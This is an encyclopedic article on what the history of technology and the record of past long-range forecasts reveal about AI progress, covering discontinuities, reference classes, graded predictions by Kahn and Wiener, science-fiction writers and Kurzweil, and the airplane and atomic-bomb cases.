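# The history of technology and of past forecasts as evidence about AI progress

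## What questions about AI are put to the history of technology?

People who must plan for the future of artificial intelligence (AI), including legislators, investors, charitable foundations and AI researchers, often look to earlier technologies for guidance. They study how steam power, the telegraph, the airplane and the atomic bomb came about, how fast each improved, and how long each took to change ordinary life. They also check how accurate past predictions about technology were. Since the mid-2010s a small group of researchers has studied these questions systematically, collecting data where earlier writers mostly had anecdotes.

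People turn to history because much of the debate about AI concerns systems that nobody can yet examine. These include artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any cognitive task as well as a human, and the systems that might follow it. Engineers can test the systems they have, but there is no direct evidence about systems more capable than any yet built. Even a forecaster who simply extends a trend in recent results has to judge from past cases how long such trends usually last. No rule settles which historical comparison is the right one, and researchers who expect rapid change and researchers who expect slow change both appeal to history.

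Some of the field's definitions compare AI with past historical transitions. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, of the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as future AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) repeats this definition but adds that it is far from obvious what would make a change in AI "comparable" to the Industrial Revolution.

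The comparison people choose also tends to depend on what concerns them about AI. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Masoud Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology when discussing risk, with the Industrial Revolution when discussing work and productivity, and with personal computers, the internet and mobile phones when discussing continuity. It concludes that societies eventually learned to govern disruptive technologies through new norms and institutions. A reader who thinks AI is unlike all of these cases can accept the paper's facts and still reject that conclusion. The International Monetary Fund's article *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) gives one reason to keep the old comparisons. Much of the economy is physical, and machines could not take it over entirely without doing work such as cutting hair and soothing crying toddlers, so even dramatic advances in AI would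 not automatically make earlier eras useless as a guide.

### Five questions that are easy to confuse

People who look to the history of technology for evidence about AI may want to know whether an advance was foreseen, whether it came suddenly, how long it took, how soon it mattered, or whether it sped up further progress. The answers to these questions often differ, even for the same technology, so arguments about AI go wrong when people use a finding on one question as evidence on another.

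Anyone who asks whether experts foresaw an advance has to specify whether they mean the capability, the method or the date, because experts can foresee one and miss another. Several teams were racing to build a laser by the end of the 1950s, so the device itself can hardly have surprised them. Yet few of these researchers expected the winning design, Theodore Maiman's, to work, according to Rick Korzekwa's *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022).

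Whether progress is sudden depends on what one measures. Korzekwa's colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, look for discontinuities, which are single advances far above the past trend. They measure the size of each one by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, Katja Grace and her co-authors put the atomic bomb at about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. They could not show that the bomb was clearly more cost-effective than older explosives, though they call the evidence on cost weak.

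Machine chess illustrates the question of how long an advance takes. Luke Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* recounts that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. The computer Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the forecast. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018, so the win did not come from a sudden leap. The length of the wait also depends on whether one counts from the first proposal, the first serious attempt or the first machine that could play at all.

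Another question is how soon an advance matters in practice. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was one of the largest jumps that Grace and her co-authors found, equal to 2,085 years of earlier progress in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean. But according to Korzekwa, the cable needed a whole day to carry a few lines of text, stopped working for long periods and failed for good after three weeks. The next cable came in 1866. He thinks first versions usually have little or no practical value, and he gives the atomic bomb as the clearest exception. The Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly and in secret from very scarce material, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything.

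A useful invention can take decades to show its full effect on people's lives, and that effect can reverse over time. The spinning jenny of the 1760s made yarn cheaper, which increased demand for cloth and for weavers, whose wages rose. Later, according to the same IMF article, inventors mechanised weaving as well, and the hand-loom weavers fell into the poverty that Friedrich Engels saw in Manchester. An observer in the jenny's early years would have drawn the opposite conclusion about machines and wages from one two generations later.

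Optical fibre shows how an advance might speed up later progress without causing a sudden jump. Engineers measure progress in telecommunications by multiplying the amount of data a line carries by the distance it carries it. On that measure, AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015. But according to Korzekwa, the doubling time fell from about six years before fibre to about two years after it, a change that someone looking only for sudden jumps would miss. He notes that one accelerating curve may fit the whole telecommunications record, and that computer hardware improved smoothly through several changes of underlying technology. He has not tested his patterns statistically, and he gives roughly even odds that at least one of the four he proposes is mostly wrong.

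### Reasoning from similar cases

Most of the vocabulary for this kind of reasoning comes from psychology, and Daniel Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'* introduces nearly all of it through a story about himself. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school curriculum and textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year of work, he asked each member to write down how much longer a finished draft would take. The guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, that the rest had taken seven to ten years, and that the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took eight years to finish the book, which nobody ever used.

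The first guesses took the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the case, such as the chapters written, the plan and the pace so far. Fox's answer took the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases. The other curriculum teams formed the reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to inform a forecast about it. The 40% failure rate was a base rate, the share of cases in a reference class that had a given outcome. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view in this instance a fluke and does not claim that his story proves the method. He defends the method on the general grounds that a well-chosen reference class at least gives a rough idea of the right range.

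A base rate is a starting point for an estimate. If we know only that a woman lives in New York City, our best guess at her height is the average for women there. If we then learn that her son is the starting centre of his high school basketball team, we should guess higher. Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts intend their counts of past jumps to serve as a similar baseline for expectations about AI, which evidence specific to AI can then shift.

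Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) writes that a planner should choose a class of comparable past projects, find the distribution of their outcomes, and then place the new project within it. He had good data for railways, whose costs had exceeded forecasts by 44.7% on average. The planner of a new line can therefore start from what past railways actually cost, regardless of the engineers' estimate. Britain's Department for Transport adopted the method for large projects in 2004.

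AI fits this procedure badly, for reasons Flyvbjerg himself gives. The class must be broad enough to yield meaningful statistics and narrow enough for a true comparison, and planners find it harder to choose one for new and unfamiliar technologies. He also concedes that an outside view may fail to predict extreme outcomes without precedent. Railways are numerous and much alike, but if AI belongs with agriculture and steam power, its class has only a handful of members and supports almost no statistics. If it belongs with inventions in general, there are plenty of cases, but many have little in common with AI. The 38 trends that AI Impacts examined, for example, include bridge spans and building heights. Much of the disagreement over what history implies for AI stems from this choice of class.

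To check the forecasters themselves, we need to measure their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. We can learn little from a record of hits and misses without stated probabilities. Muehlhauser (2019) explains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that if half of someone's predictions came true, we should judge that person very differently depending on whether the forecasts were made with 50% or 90% confidence. Good calibration doesn't by itself prove insight, because anyone can achieve it by giving a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads.

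A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the cases examined are not a fair sample of all cases. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* gives the example of someone who catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, and concludes that the pond holds no small ones. The catch doesn't support that conclusion if small fish slip through the net. Writers on technology often rely on similarly skewed samples. Muehlhauser observes that those who think long-range forecasting is feasible list a few old predictions that look prescient, while those who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly. In their study of jumps, Grace and her co-authors deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to contain them, and they say their counts can at best give a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

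### Where the inquiry came from

Organised forecasting of technology largely developed in the decades after the Second World War. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the Air Force, devised the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, the organisers send back a summary of the answers, and the experts comment or revise their ratings in response. By the 1960s forecasters were producing long lists of dated predictions about computers, medicine, energy and weather. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) became one of the best known. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) later used the Delphi technique to draw up an agenda for research on AI forecasting.

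In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Miles Brundage (2015) found little formal analysis of what drove the field's progress or how quickly it might continue, even though forecasters had extrapolated progress in other technologies with some success. Researchers had built plenty of tests designed to measure an AI system at one moment, but had not tried to explain how the field had reached that point or where it would go next. Surveys and predictions mostly concerned when "human-level" AI would arrive, a target Brundage thought too crude because machines already far exceeded people at some tasks.

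Two organisations with a practical interest in the answer took up the historical work. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014. It grew out of an experiment in ranking philanthropic causes by structured argument, and they turned to AI, as AI Impacts recounts, when they saw how little research existed on considerations that mattered to so many decisions, their own included. Public discussion of such questions, in the group's description, was ["AI Impacts"]

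 "highly fragmented and of limited credibility".

Grace and her co-authors were interested in sudden jumps because they reason that if advanced AI arrives through a large one, it is more likely to come sooner than predicted, shift power sharply and be dangerous. They think researchers should then study how to prepare for it or get warning of it, and spend less effort on projecting present trends. The journalist Jeremy Hsu (2015) reported in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* that the group offered $50 to $500 in 2015 for good historical examples of abrupt progress. Part of the group's money came from Elon Musk, through a Future of Life Institute grant programme.

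Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It also helped fund AI Impacts, giving over $180,000 by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*. The two organisations' work therefore shares some funding and many concerns, and is not wholly independent.

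Muehlhauser did much of Open Philanthropy's own historical research. He began with a short study of when advanced AI might arrive, *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015). The following year he examined old predictions about AI, because he and his colleagues had encountered the argument that people in the field had always oversold it, so current forecasts were probably too optimistic too. He also began to check long-range forecasts about technology in general, starting with Kahn and Wiener's book, in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). A foundation that makes grants hoping for results decades later needs to know how far ahead anyone can forecast. Muehlhauser then commissioned a follow-up to an unusually well-documented review of past technology forecasts, in which the same researchers would study predictions that reached ten years or more into the future.

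## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

*The Year 2000* is easier to grade than most old forecasts because Kahn and Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) gave the list to eight experts from industry and universities. According to Muehlhauser (2017), each expert independently graded the forecasts on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" for a remarkable prediction that had come true, through "Not Yet" in the middle, to "What?" for a prediction that looked absurd in hindsight. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was in the top two, and about 45 of the hundred met that standard.

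About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. The experts gave their highest grades to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers, and their lowest to those of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and inexpensive missile defence. Albright thinks the computing forecasts did well because the technology was already improving steadily and getting cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend a visible trend.

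Kahn and Wiener were far more confident than their 45% hit rate warranted. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. On a lenient reading, they meant only that most items had a chance of perhaps 65 to 90%. Muehlhauser rejects this reading because they go on to list 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they call even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between about 17% and 83%. Each item on the main list should therefore have had a probability above 83%, and if the forecasts had been well calibrated, more than 83 of the hundred innovations would have arrived. Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, more so than political pundits typically are about the next few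 years.

Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, draws a different lesson from the same numbers. He accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, and suspects that the habits of their time discouraged them from stating their doubts. But he treats this as separate from whether they could make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. He thinks readers can ignore the forecasters' confidence and still learn something from a list of predictions of which nearly half came true.

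### Panels of experts

RAND tried to improve on individual judgement by organising groups. Helmer (1967), in *Analysis of the Future*, hoped that planners would replace "haphazard intuitive gambles" with careful analysis, and his main tool was the Delphi method. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, applied the method to subjects including scientific breakthroughs and population.

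One question for the population panel was how many people would be alive in 2000. Delphi panellists answer separately and don't know who else is taking part. Before reporting back to the panel, the organisers condense the reasons people gave for extreme answers, so that a forceful writer carries no more weight than a hesitant one. Panellists can therefore exchange arguments, as they would in a meeting, without being influenced by rank or eloquence.

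Researchers have since used the technique thousands of times, but that is little evidence of its accuracy. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, reports an extensive set of experiments that RAND ran in the spring and summer of 1968 to evaluate the procedure. These experiments could only score questions whose answers were available by 1969, so they couldn't show how well a panel forecasts thirty years ahead. That would have required checking old forecasts decades later, and Muehlhauser found no sign that the organisers or funders of even the best-known long-range exercises ever did so.

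Other researchers have done some of this checking. Muehlhauser wanted to extend a well-documented 2013 review by Fye and colleagues, who collected forecasts from published documents, compared each one with what had happened, and released spreadsheets of all their sources, forecasts and verdicts. Mullins, who had written up the procedure in 2012, produced a follow-up in 2018 on forecasts of ten years or more. The team registered its plan in advance, which made it harder to choose a method after seeing the results. Even so, Muehlhauser found the results difficult to learn from, and he was unconvinced by both studies' estimates of how well random guesses would have scored.

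Kott and Perconti, also in 2018, assessed forecasts of military technology made 20 to 30 years ahead. Karnofsky quotes overall accuracy rates of 76% and 37% from two papers on Muehlhauser's list, one of which is theirs. He had read only the abstracts, and he warns that the rates mean little unless the reader knows how challenging the predictions were. A team that collects mostly safe predictions will report a high rate even if the forecasters had no special skill.

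### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Muehlhauser reviewed several collections of past technology forecasts in 2019 and concluded that they teach us very little. His most basic complaint is that forecasts were often worded too vaguely to check. In 1964, forecasters predicted that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet has grown steadily since the late 1960s, so this came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another forecast from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Some forecasts were more precise. One from 1972 was that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can compare with the measurements.

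Even a precise forecast may be hard to check if nobody kept the right records. A forecaster in 1967 expected the United States to have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Mullins's team found two sources for the true figure, but the sources differed substantially, and one counted people from age 15. The team had similar trouble with a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000. It isn't obvious what counts as a city, and the sources gave figures for other years, so the team had to estimate the number for 2000.

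Most forecasters also leave out how sure they are. A 1977 forecast put the average fuel economy of American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon. If the forecaster was almost certain, an average of 25 would be a serious failure, but if this range was only the most likely of several possibilities, the same result would hardly count against them. Words such as "possibly" and "likely" don't help much, because people use them for very different probabilities. This is why Muehlhauser had to reconstruct Kahn and Wiener's confidence from a remark about betting odds.

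Another problem is the lack of a baseline, the score that a simple method would have achieved on the same questions. Albright's experts agreed that satellites now broadcast directly to homes, as Kahn and Wiener had forecast. But we can't tell how much credit the two deserve without knowing what other informed people expected in 1967, and we have no poll from the time. For quantities such as population, a researcher could use a straight-line extension of the earlier trend as the baseline. For questions with a fixed set of answers, the baseline can be pure chance. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts whether a country's borders would stay the same, expand or contract, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. We can't calculate an equivalent figure for whether a technology such as human hibernation will be developed.

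Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters had much incentive to be accurate, since the organisers of these exercises seldom planned to check the forecasts or had forecasters compete on the same questions. Even if one group were more accurate, we usually couldn't tell why, because researchers rarely assign forecasting methods at random. A method may look good only because the people who chose it were better informed or applied it to easier questions.

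### Three science-fiction writers

Karnofsky wanted a simpler test that was closer to forecasts about advanced AI. He commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. All three had thought a good deal about future technology but were famous for their stories. So Arb ignored the fiction and searched 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction. Arb's staff and contractors marked each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend behind it.

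Karnofsky counted only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. He calculated hit rates by dividing the number of correct predictions by the total number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out the ambiguous group. The table gives his rates and the rates that result if every ambiguous prediction or near miss counts as a failure.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate if ambiguous cases count as failures | Karnofsky's hit rate, difficulty 4 or 5 only |
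|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a crewed expedition, and that callers would use telephone screens to study documents and photographs. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky found Clarke's correct predictions less surprising and Heinlein unserious. Overall, he judged the record fine, about what one would expect from thoughtful people making a casual effort. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022) gives Arb's own verdict, that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

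Karnofsky chose the three writers without looking at their record, to avoid picking people who were famous for being right, but some selection effect may remain. A reader commenting on his article pointed out that science fiction ages badly when its author misjudges the future, so writers with poor foresight may have been less likely to join the Big Three. Another reader said Asimov was also a well-known futurologist who often appeared on television to discuss the future.

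### Why another scorer found the record poor

Spicer notes in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* that this kind of subjective scoring has critics, and cites one, the software engineer Dan Luu. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and looked for predictions old enough to grade. He put the accuracy of the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10%. He couldn't properly score several others, including Alvin Toffler, the author of *Future Shock*, because their predictions were too vague or looked too far ahead. Luu concluded that most futurists have a poor record and that many understand their subjects only superficially.

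Luu's percentages differ from Karnofsky's partly because they cover different forecasters. Luu accepts that the three science-fiction writers would still score significantly higher than his futurists if Arb had marked them more strictly. The rest of the gap comes from the marking, as one of Heinlein's predictions shows. In 1949 he wrote that a continent-wide radar net run by an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb's scorers marked this as correct, apparently because autopilots and an American airborne command post seemed close enough. A reader objected that Heinlein meant computers actively directing the planes, and quoted his 1980 remark that such a system "ought to be built". Arb's data collector then agreed to change the mark to ambiguous, though the reader thought the prediction was a complete miss.

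A correct prediction raises the hit rate and a wrong one lowers it, but Karnofsky's calculation leaves out ambiguous ones. Luu grades predictions as written, so he would probably mark the radar net prediction wrong because of the word "all". He leaves out predictions that are truly ambiguous but counts near misses as wrong. Arb put both kinds in a single group, so Luu's rule would give a figure between the two overall rates in the table. Changing the verdict on the radar net alone moves Heinlein's overall rate by less than two percentage points. But similar choices come up throughout the collection, and Asimov's rate changes by nine points depending on how the ambiguous group is treated.

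A strict reading of a forecast doesn't always give the fairer mark. Heinlein also wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. On its own, that sentence looks clearly correct, since Yuri Gagarin reached orbit in 1961, but Arb marked it as wrong. In the original essay, it appears in a passage about old people retiring to the Moon, which suggests that Heinlein meant mass travel.

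Scores also depend on how graders treat easy predictions. Arb gave full marks to predictions that the consequences of pollution would become more apparent with time and that computers "may well" be used to foster human creativity. Luu would not have scored either, because the first only says that an existing trend will continue and the second could never be false. Karnofsky keeps such predictions but also looks separately at the ones Arb rated as difficult. This matters most for Heinlein, who got only one of 17 difficult predictions right. Some of his successes were easy predictions, such as that nobody would have invented time travel.

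The difficulty ratings are judgements made in hindsight. Between drafts of Karnofsky's article, Arb lowered its difficulty rating for Clarke's 1964 prediction that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were, a change Karnofsky disagreed with. In his strictest category, difficult predictions about technology with a definite date, Asimov's hit rate is 83%, but this is based on five successes among only six clear verdicts.

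Spicer tested how closely another marker would agree with Arb by having language models extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. Ten predictions matched Arb's, and the model gave seven of them the same score and generally marked the others more harshly. The sample is tiny, but even the more consistent of the two models extracted between 12 and 17 predictions from the same article on different runs, so markers can disagree even about what counts as a prediction.

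### Kurzweil's dated predictions

Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy range from 7% to 86%, even though he attached dates to many of his predictions, which should make them easier to score. The higher figure comes from Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. Diamandis counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as essentially correct because they were only a year or two off. Luu found four successes among the 59 predictions he could rate on the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited. Luu graded strictly. For example, Kurzweil had said that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, and Luu marked this as wrong because only the book-sized ones were in use.

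Stuart Armstrong organised two larger assessments with volunteers, both of predictions that Kurzweil published in 1999. According to Karnofsky, the 2013 assessment found that about as many of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. The predictions for 2019 did much worse in the 2020 assessment. The volunteers rated 52% of them flatly false, and the false and weakly false predictions outnumbered the true and weakly true ones by almost three to one.

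Luu objects that these percentages are shares of all the votes cast. Volunteers could skip predictions, so some predictions received more votes than others and counted for more in the totals. Eight people gave 506 ratings of the 172 predictions for 2009, about three per prediction, and only Armstrong rated them all. Luu prefers to average the votes for each prediction. By that method, three of the 105 predictions for 2019, or about 3%, fall in the "true" category, compared with 12% of the votes.

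His method also lowers the share that is flatly false, from 52% of the votes to 32 of the 105 predictions (about 30%), because averages tend towards the middle whenever volunteers disagree. The low figure for "true" therefore partly reflects that disagreement. The 2019 predictions did badly under either method.

Karnofsky describes Kurzweil as too aggressive but with some notable hits, and thinks he may eventually look prescient but early. Luu replies that the hits were mostly safe predictions, such as no global economic collapse by 2019 and wide use of cochlear implants. If so, they lend little support to Kurzweil's theory that technological progress accelerates. A prediction that comes true ten years late may still help someone deciding which technologies to watch, but anyone who built a factory based on the predicted date would have lost money.

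### Which forecasts did better

Computing and communications stand out in Albright's results, and Arb's data show a related pattern, in which predictions about what technology would be able to do were right more often than predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Asimov got 73% of his purely technical predictions right and, by subtraction, about 32% of the rest. For Clarke the figures are 51% and 40%, and for Heinlein 41% and 19%. An earlier essay, *Futurism’s Track Record*, similarly concluded that futurists are often too optimistic about timing and are poor at foreseeing the social consequences of a technology or which products will sell. All three writers did better on technical predictions, which is some reason to believe the gap is real, but the same small team did all the marking, and Asimov's technical score rests on only 15 clear verdicts.

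The evidence on forecasting methods is weaker. Luu found that his futurists tended to apply one or two big ideas to everything and seldom learned from their mistakes. The people he thought more accurate, including senior Microsoft executives of the 1990s and the programmer Steve Yegge, knew their subjects in depth. In 2004 Yegge made nine predictions, mostly about the next five to ten years, and got about half right. But Luu chose these people from memory because he already thought they had done well, and Yegge's predictions covered a shorter period than those of most of the futurists. Luu also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all 23 of his settled bets, largely by betting against other people's extreme claims. This strategy earns an excellent score but will hardly ever identify a major change before it is obvious.

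The specialists in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' Delphi study considered statistical methods more promising than expert judgement for forecasting AI, with judgement as a useful supplement. This fits Albright's explanation of why the computing forecasts succeeded. But the Delphi result is only the opinion of a dozen people about which methods should work, and Albright identified the helpful trends after he knew which forecasts had come true.

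One would expect accuracy to fall as forecasters look further ahead, and Kurzweil did worse at twenty years than at ten. But his two sets of predictions covered different things, so the extra decade may not be the whole explanation. The best-known evidence comes from Tetlock, who asked political experts for forecasts of between one and 25 years. People often cite his work for the claim that expert accuracy declines towards chance after about five years. Muehlhauser found a smaller decline than he had expected in the scores Tetlock published in 2005. Tetlock's "long-term" group was mostly three-to-five-year forecasts, because only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. His later Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, mostly used questions that resolved within six months.

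Asimov and Clarke were right about nearly half of their clearly gradeable predictions at thirty years or more, which seems to conflict with a five-year limit on forecasting. But most of their predictions had no clear date, and Arb assigned these the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The subjects also differ. Tetlock asked about election results, growth rates and defence spending, which can move in either direction from year to year, whereas a prediction of a new device is often right if engineers build it at any time before the deadline.

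## Did experts foresee the airplane and the atomic bomb?

Arb and Luu mostly graded predictions that something would happen. People who fear being caught unprepared care more about the opposite error, when an expert calls a technology impossible or distant and it then arrives. The airplane and the atomic bomb are the standard examples. Writers on AI usually give each a sentence or two, which leaves out details that affect what the cases can show.

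### The airplane

The best-documented doubter is Simon Newcomb, an astronomer and one of the most famous American scientists of his day. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he argued that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight, but its wing area by only four and its engine power by less than eight. Newcomb inferred that the smallest possible machine would fly first, and that it would carry "nothing heavier than an insect". He thought inventors would need some new metal or some new force to carry a man.

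Newcomb also argued from the history of technology that nineteenth-century advances were no reason to expect an invention that people had long sought and never found. He thought a wise person in 1801, asked to imagine the coming century, would probably have named the flying machine but not the railway, the steamship, the telegraph or the telephone. Mathematicians had tried for thousands of years to construct a square equal in area to a given circle before proving it impossible, and Newcomb thought flight might also be impossible.

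His rule about weight and area is correct, but only for machines of the same design. An engineer building a larger machine can change the shape, the materials or the engine. There was also contrary evidence by then. In 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown an unmanned steam-driven model weighing over 20 pounds for more than half a mile.

Langley then built a full-sized machine with government money. He launched it from a houseboat on the Potomac on 7 October 1903, and it fell into the river. A second attempt on 8 December also failed. Newcomb published another article, "The Outlook for the Flying Machine", on 22 October, between the two attempts. In the article, which appears in his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, he wrote that flight needs "a great discovery, not a great invention". He doubted that anyone could make a flying machine from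 steel, cloth and wire with electric or steam power. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he added that only speed would hold the machine up, so a pilot who stopped would fall like a dead weight.

Eight weeks after the article, on 17 December 1903, Wilbur and Orville Wright made four powered flights in North Carolina. The longest lasted 59 seconds and covered over half a mile through the air, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*. The brothers used a petrol engine, with no new metal or force, and had learned to control an aircraft by practising on gliders. They also did not need to stop in mid-air, because a pilot can glide down and lose speed on the ground.

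Newcomb was less absolute than his reputation suggests. In the October article, as quoted by Today in Science History, he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would bring natural forces able to carry people between continents faster than a bird. He also claimed to have demonstrated that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could work, but only for flight over long distances. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled that claim in 1911, when a pilot had just made such a journey. The Wrights' first flights had not refuted the claim, because none of them lasted even a minute.

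By October 1905 the Wright brothers could bank, circle and stay up for half an hour, but Newcomb still thought his 1903 article worth reprinting in 1906. In the preface to *Side-lights on Astronomy*, he explains that he drew the chapter mainly from that article and partly from the earlier one. The book replaces the phrase "quite likely" with "not impossible".

He may not have believed the reports. The Wrights were still unknown to the press and public when they stopped flying in October 1905, and they did not fly again until 1908. The Henry Ford's *The Wrights* describes five years of relative seclusion in which they improved the machine and sought a patent. Their secrecy kept imitators away but led people to doubt them, until Wilbur flew before crowds near Le Mans in 1908. Later that year, Wilbur told the Aéro-Club de France that in 1901 he had told Orville men would not fly for fifty years.

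### The atomic bomb

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". At the time, physicists broke up nuclei by firing particles at them. Nearly all the particles missed, so an experiment used far more energy than it released.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech and looked for a way around the problem. He reasoned that if some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the process would sustain itself in a chain reaction. One neutron would produce two, two would produce four, and after eighty doublings there would be about 10<sup>24</sup>, roughly the number of atoms in a pound of uranium. Szilard did not know which element, if any, would behave like this.

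In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process called fission. A chain reaction would be possible only if fission also released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, and nobody yet knew whether it did.

Early in 1939 Szilard asked his fellow physicist Isidor Rabi what Enrico Fermi, the leading authority on neutrons, thought of the idea of a chain reaction. Rabi reported that Fermi had said "Nuts!", and the two of them went to ask him why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons, in which case a chain reaction could perhaps be made. Rabi asked what he meant by remote. "Well, ten per cent," Fermi answered. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. *Being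 Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quotes this exchange from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*.

Within months, experiments showed that fission does release neutrons. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, prepared with Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs. On 2 December 1942 Fermi himself supervised the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite on a squash court at the University of Chicago. By then the American work was secret, and most of the world first heard of atomic weapons when the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

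Whether experts foresaw the bomb depends on the expert and the year. In 1933 the most eminent authority dismissed atomic power. In early 1939 Fermi thought one necessary step was unlikely, while Szilard and Rabi took the possibility of a bomb seriously. By that August, six years before Hiroshima, several physicists were alarmed enough to write to the President.

### The argument from these cases to AI

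In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky uses the airplane and the atomic bomb to argue against postponing work on AI safety until AGI looks close. He begins with an experiment, published by Bibb Latané and John Darley in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back mainly for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm removes that fear because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expects no such signal for AGI before someone has built it.

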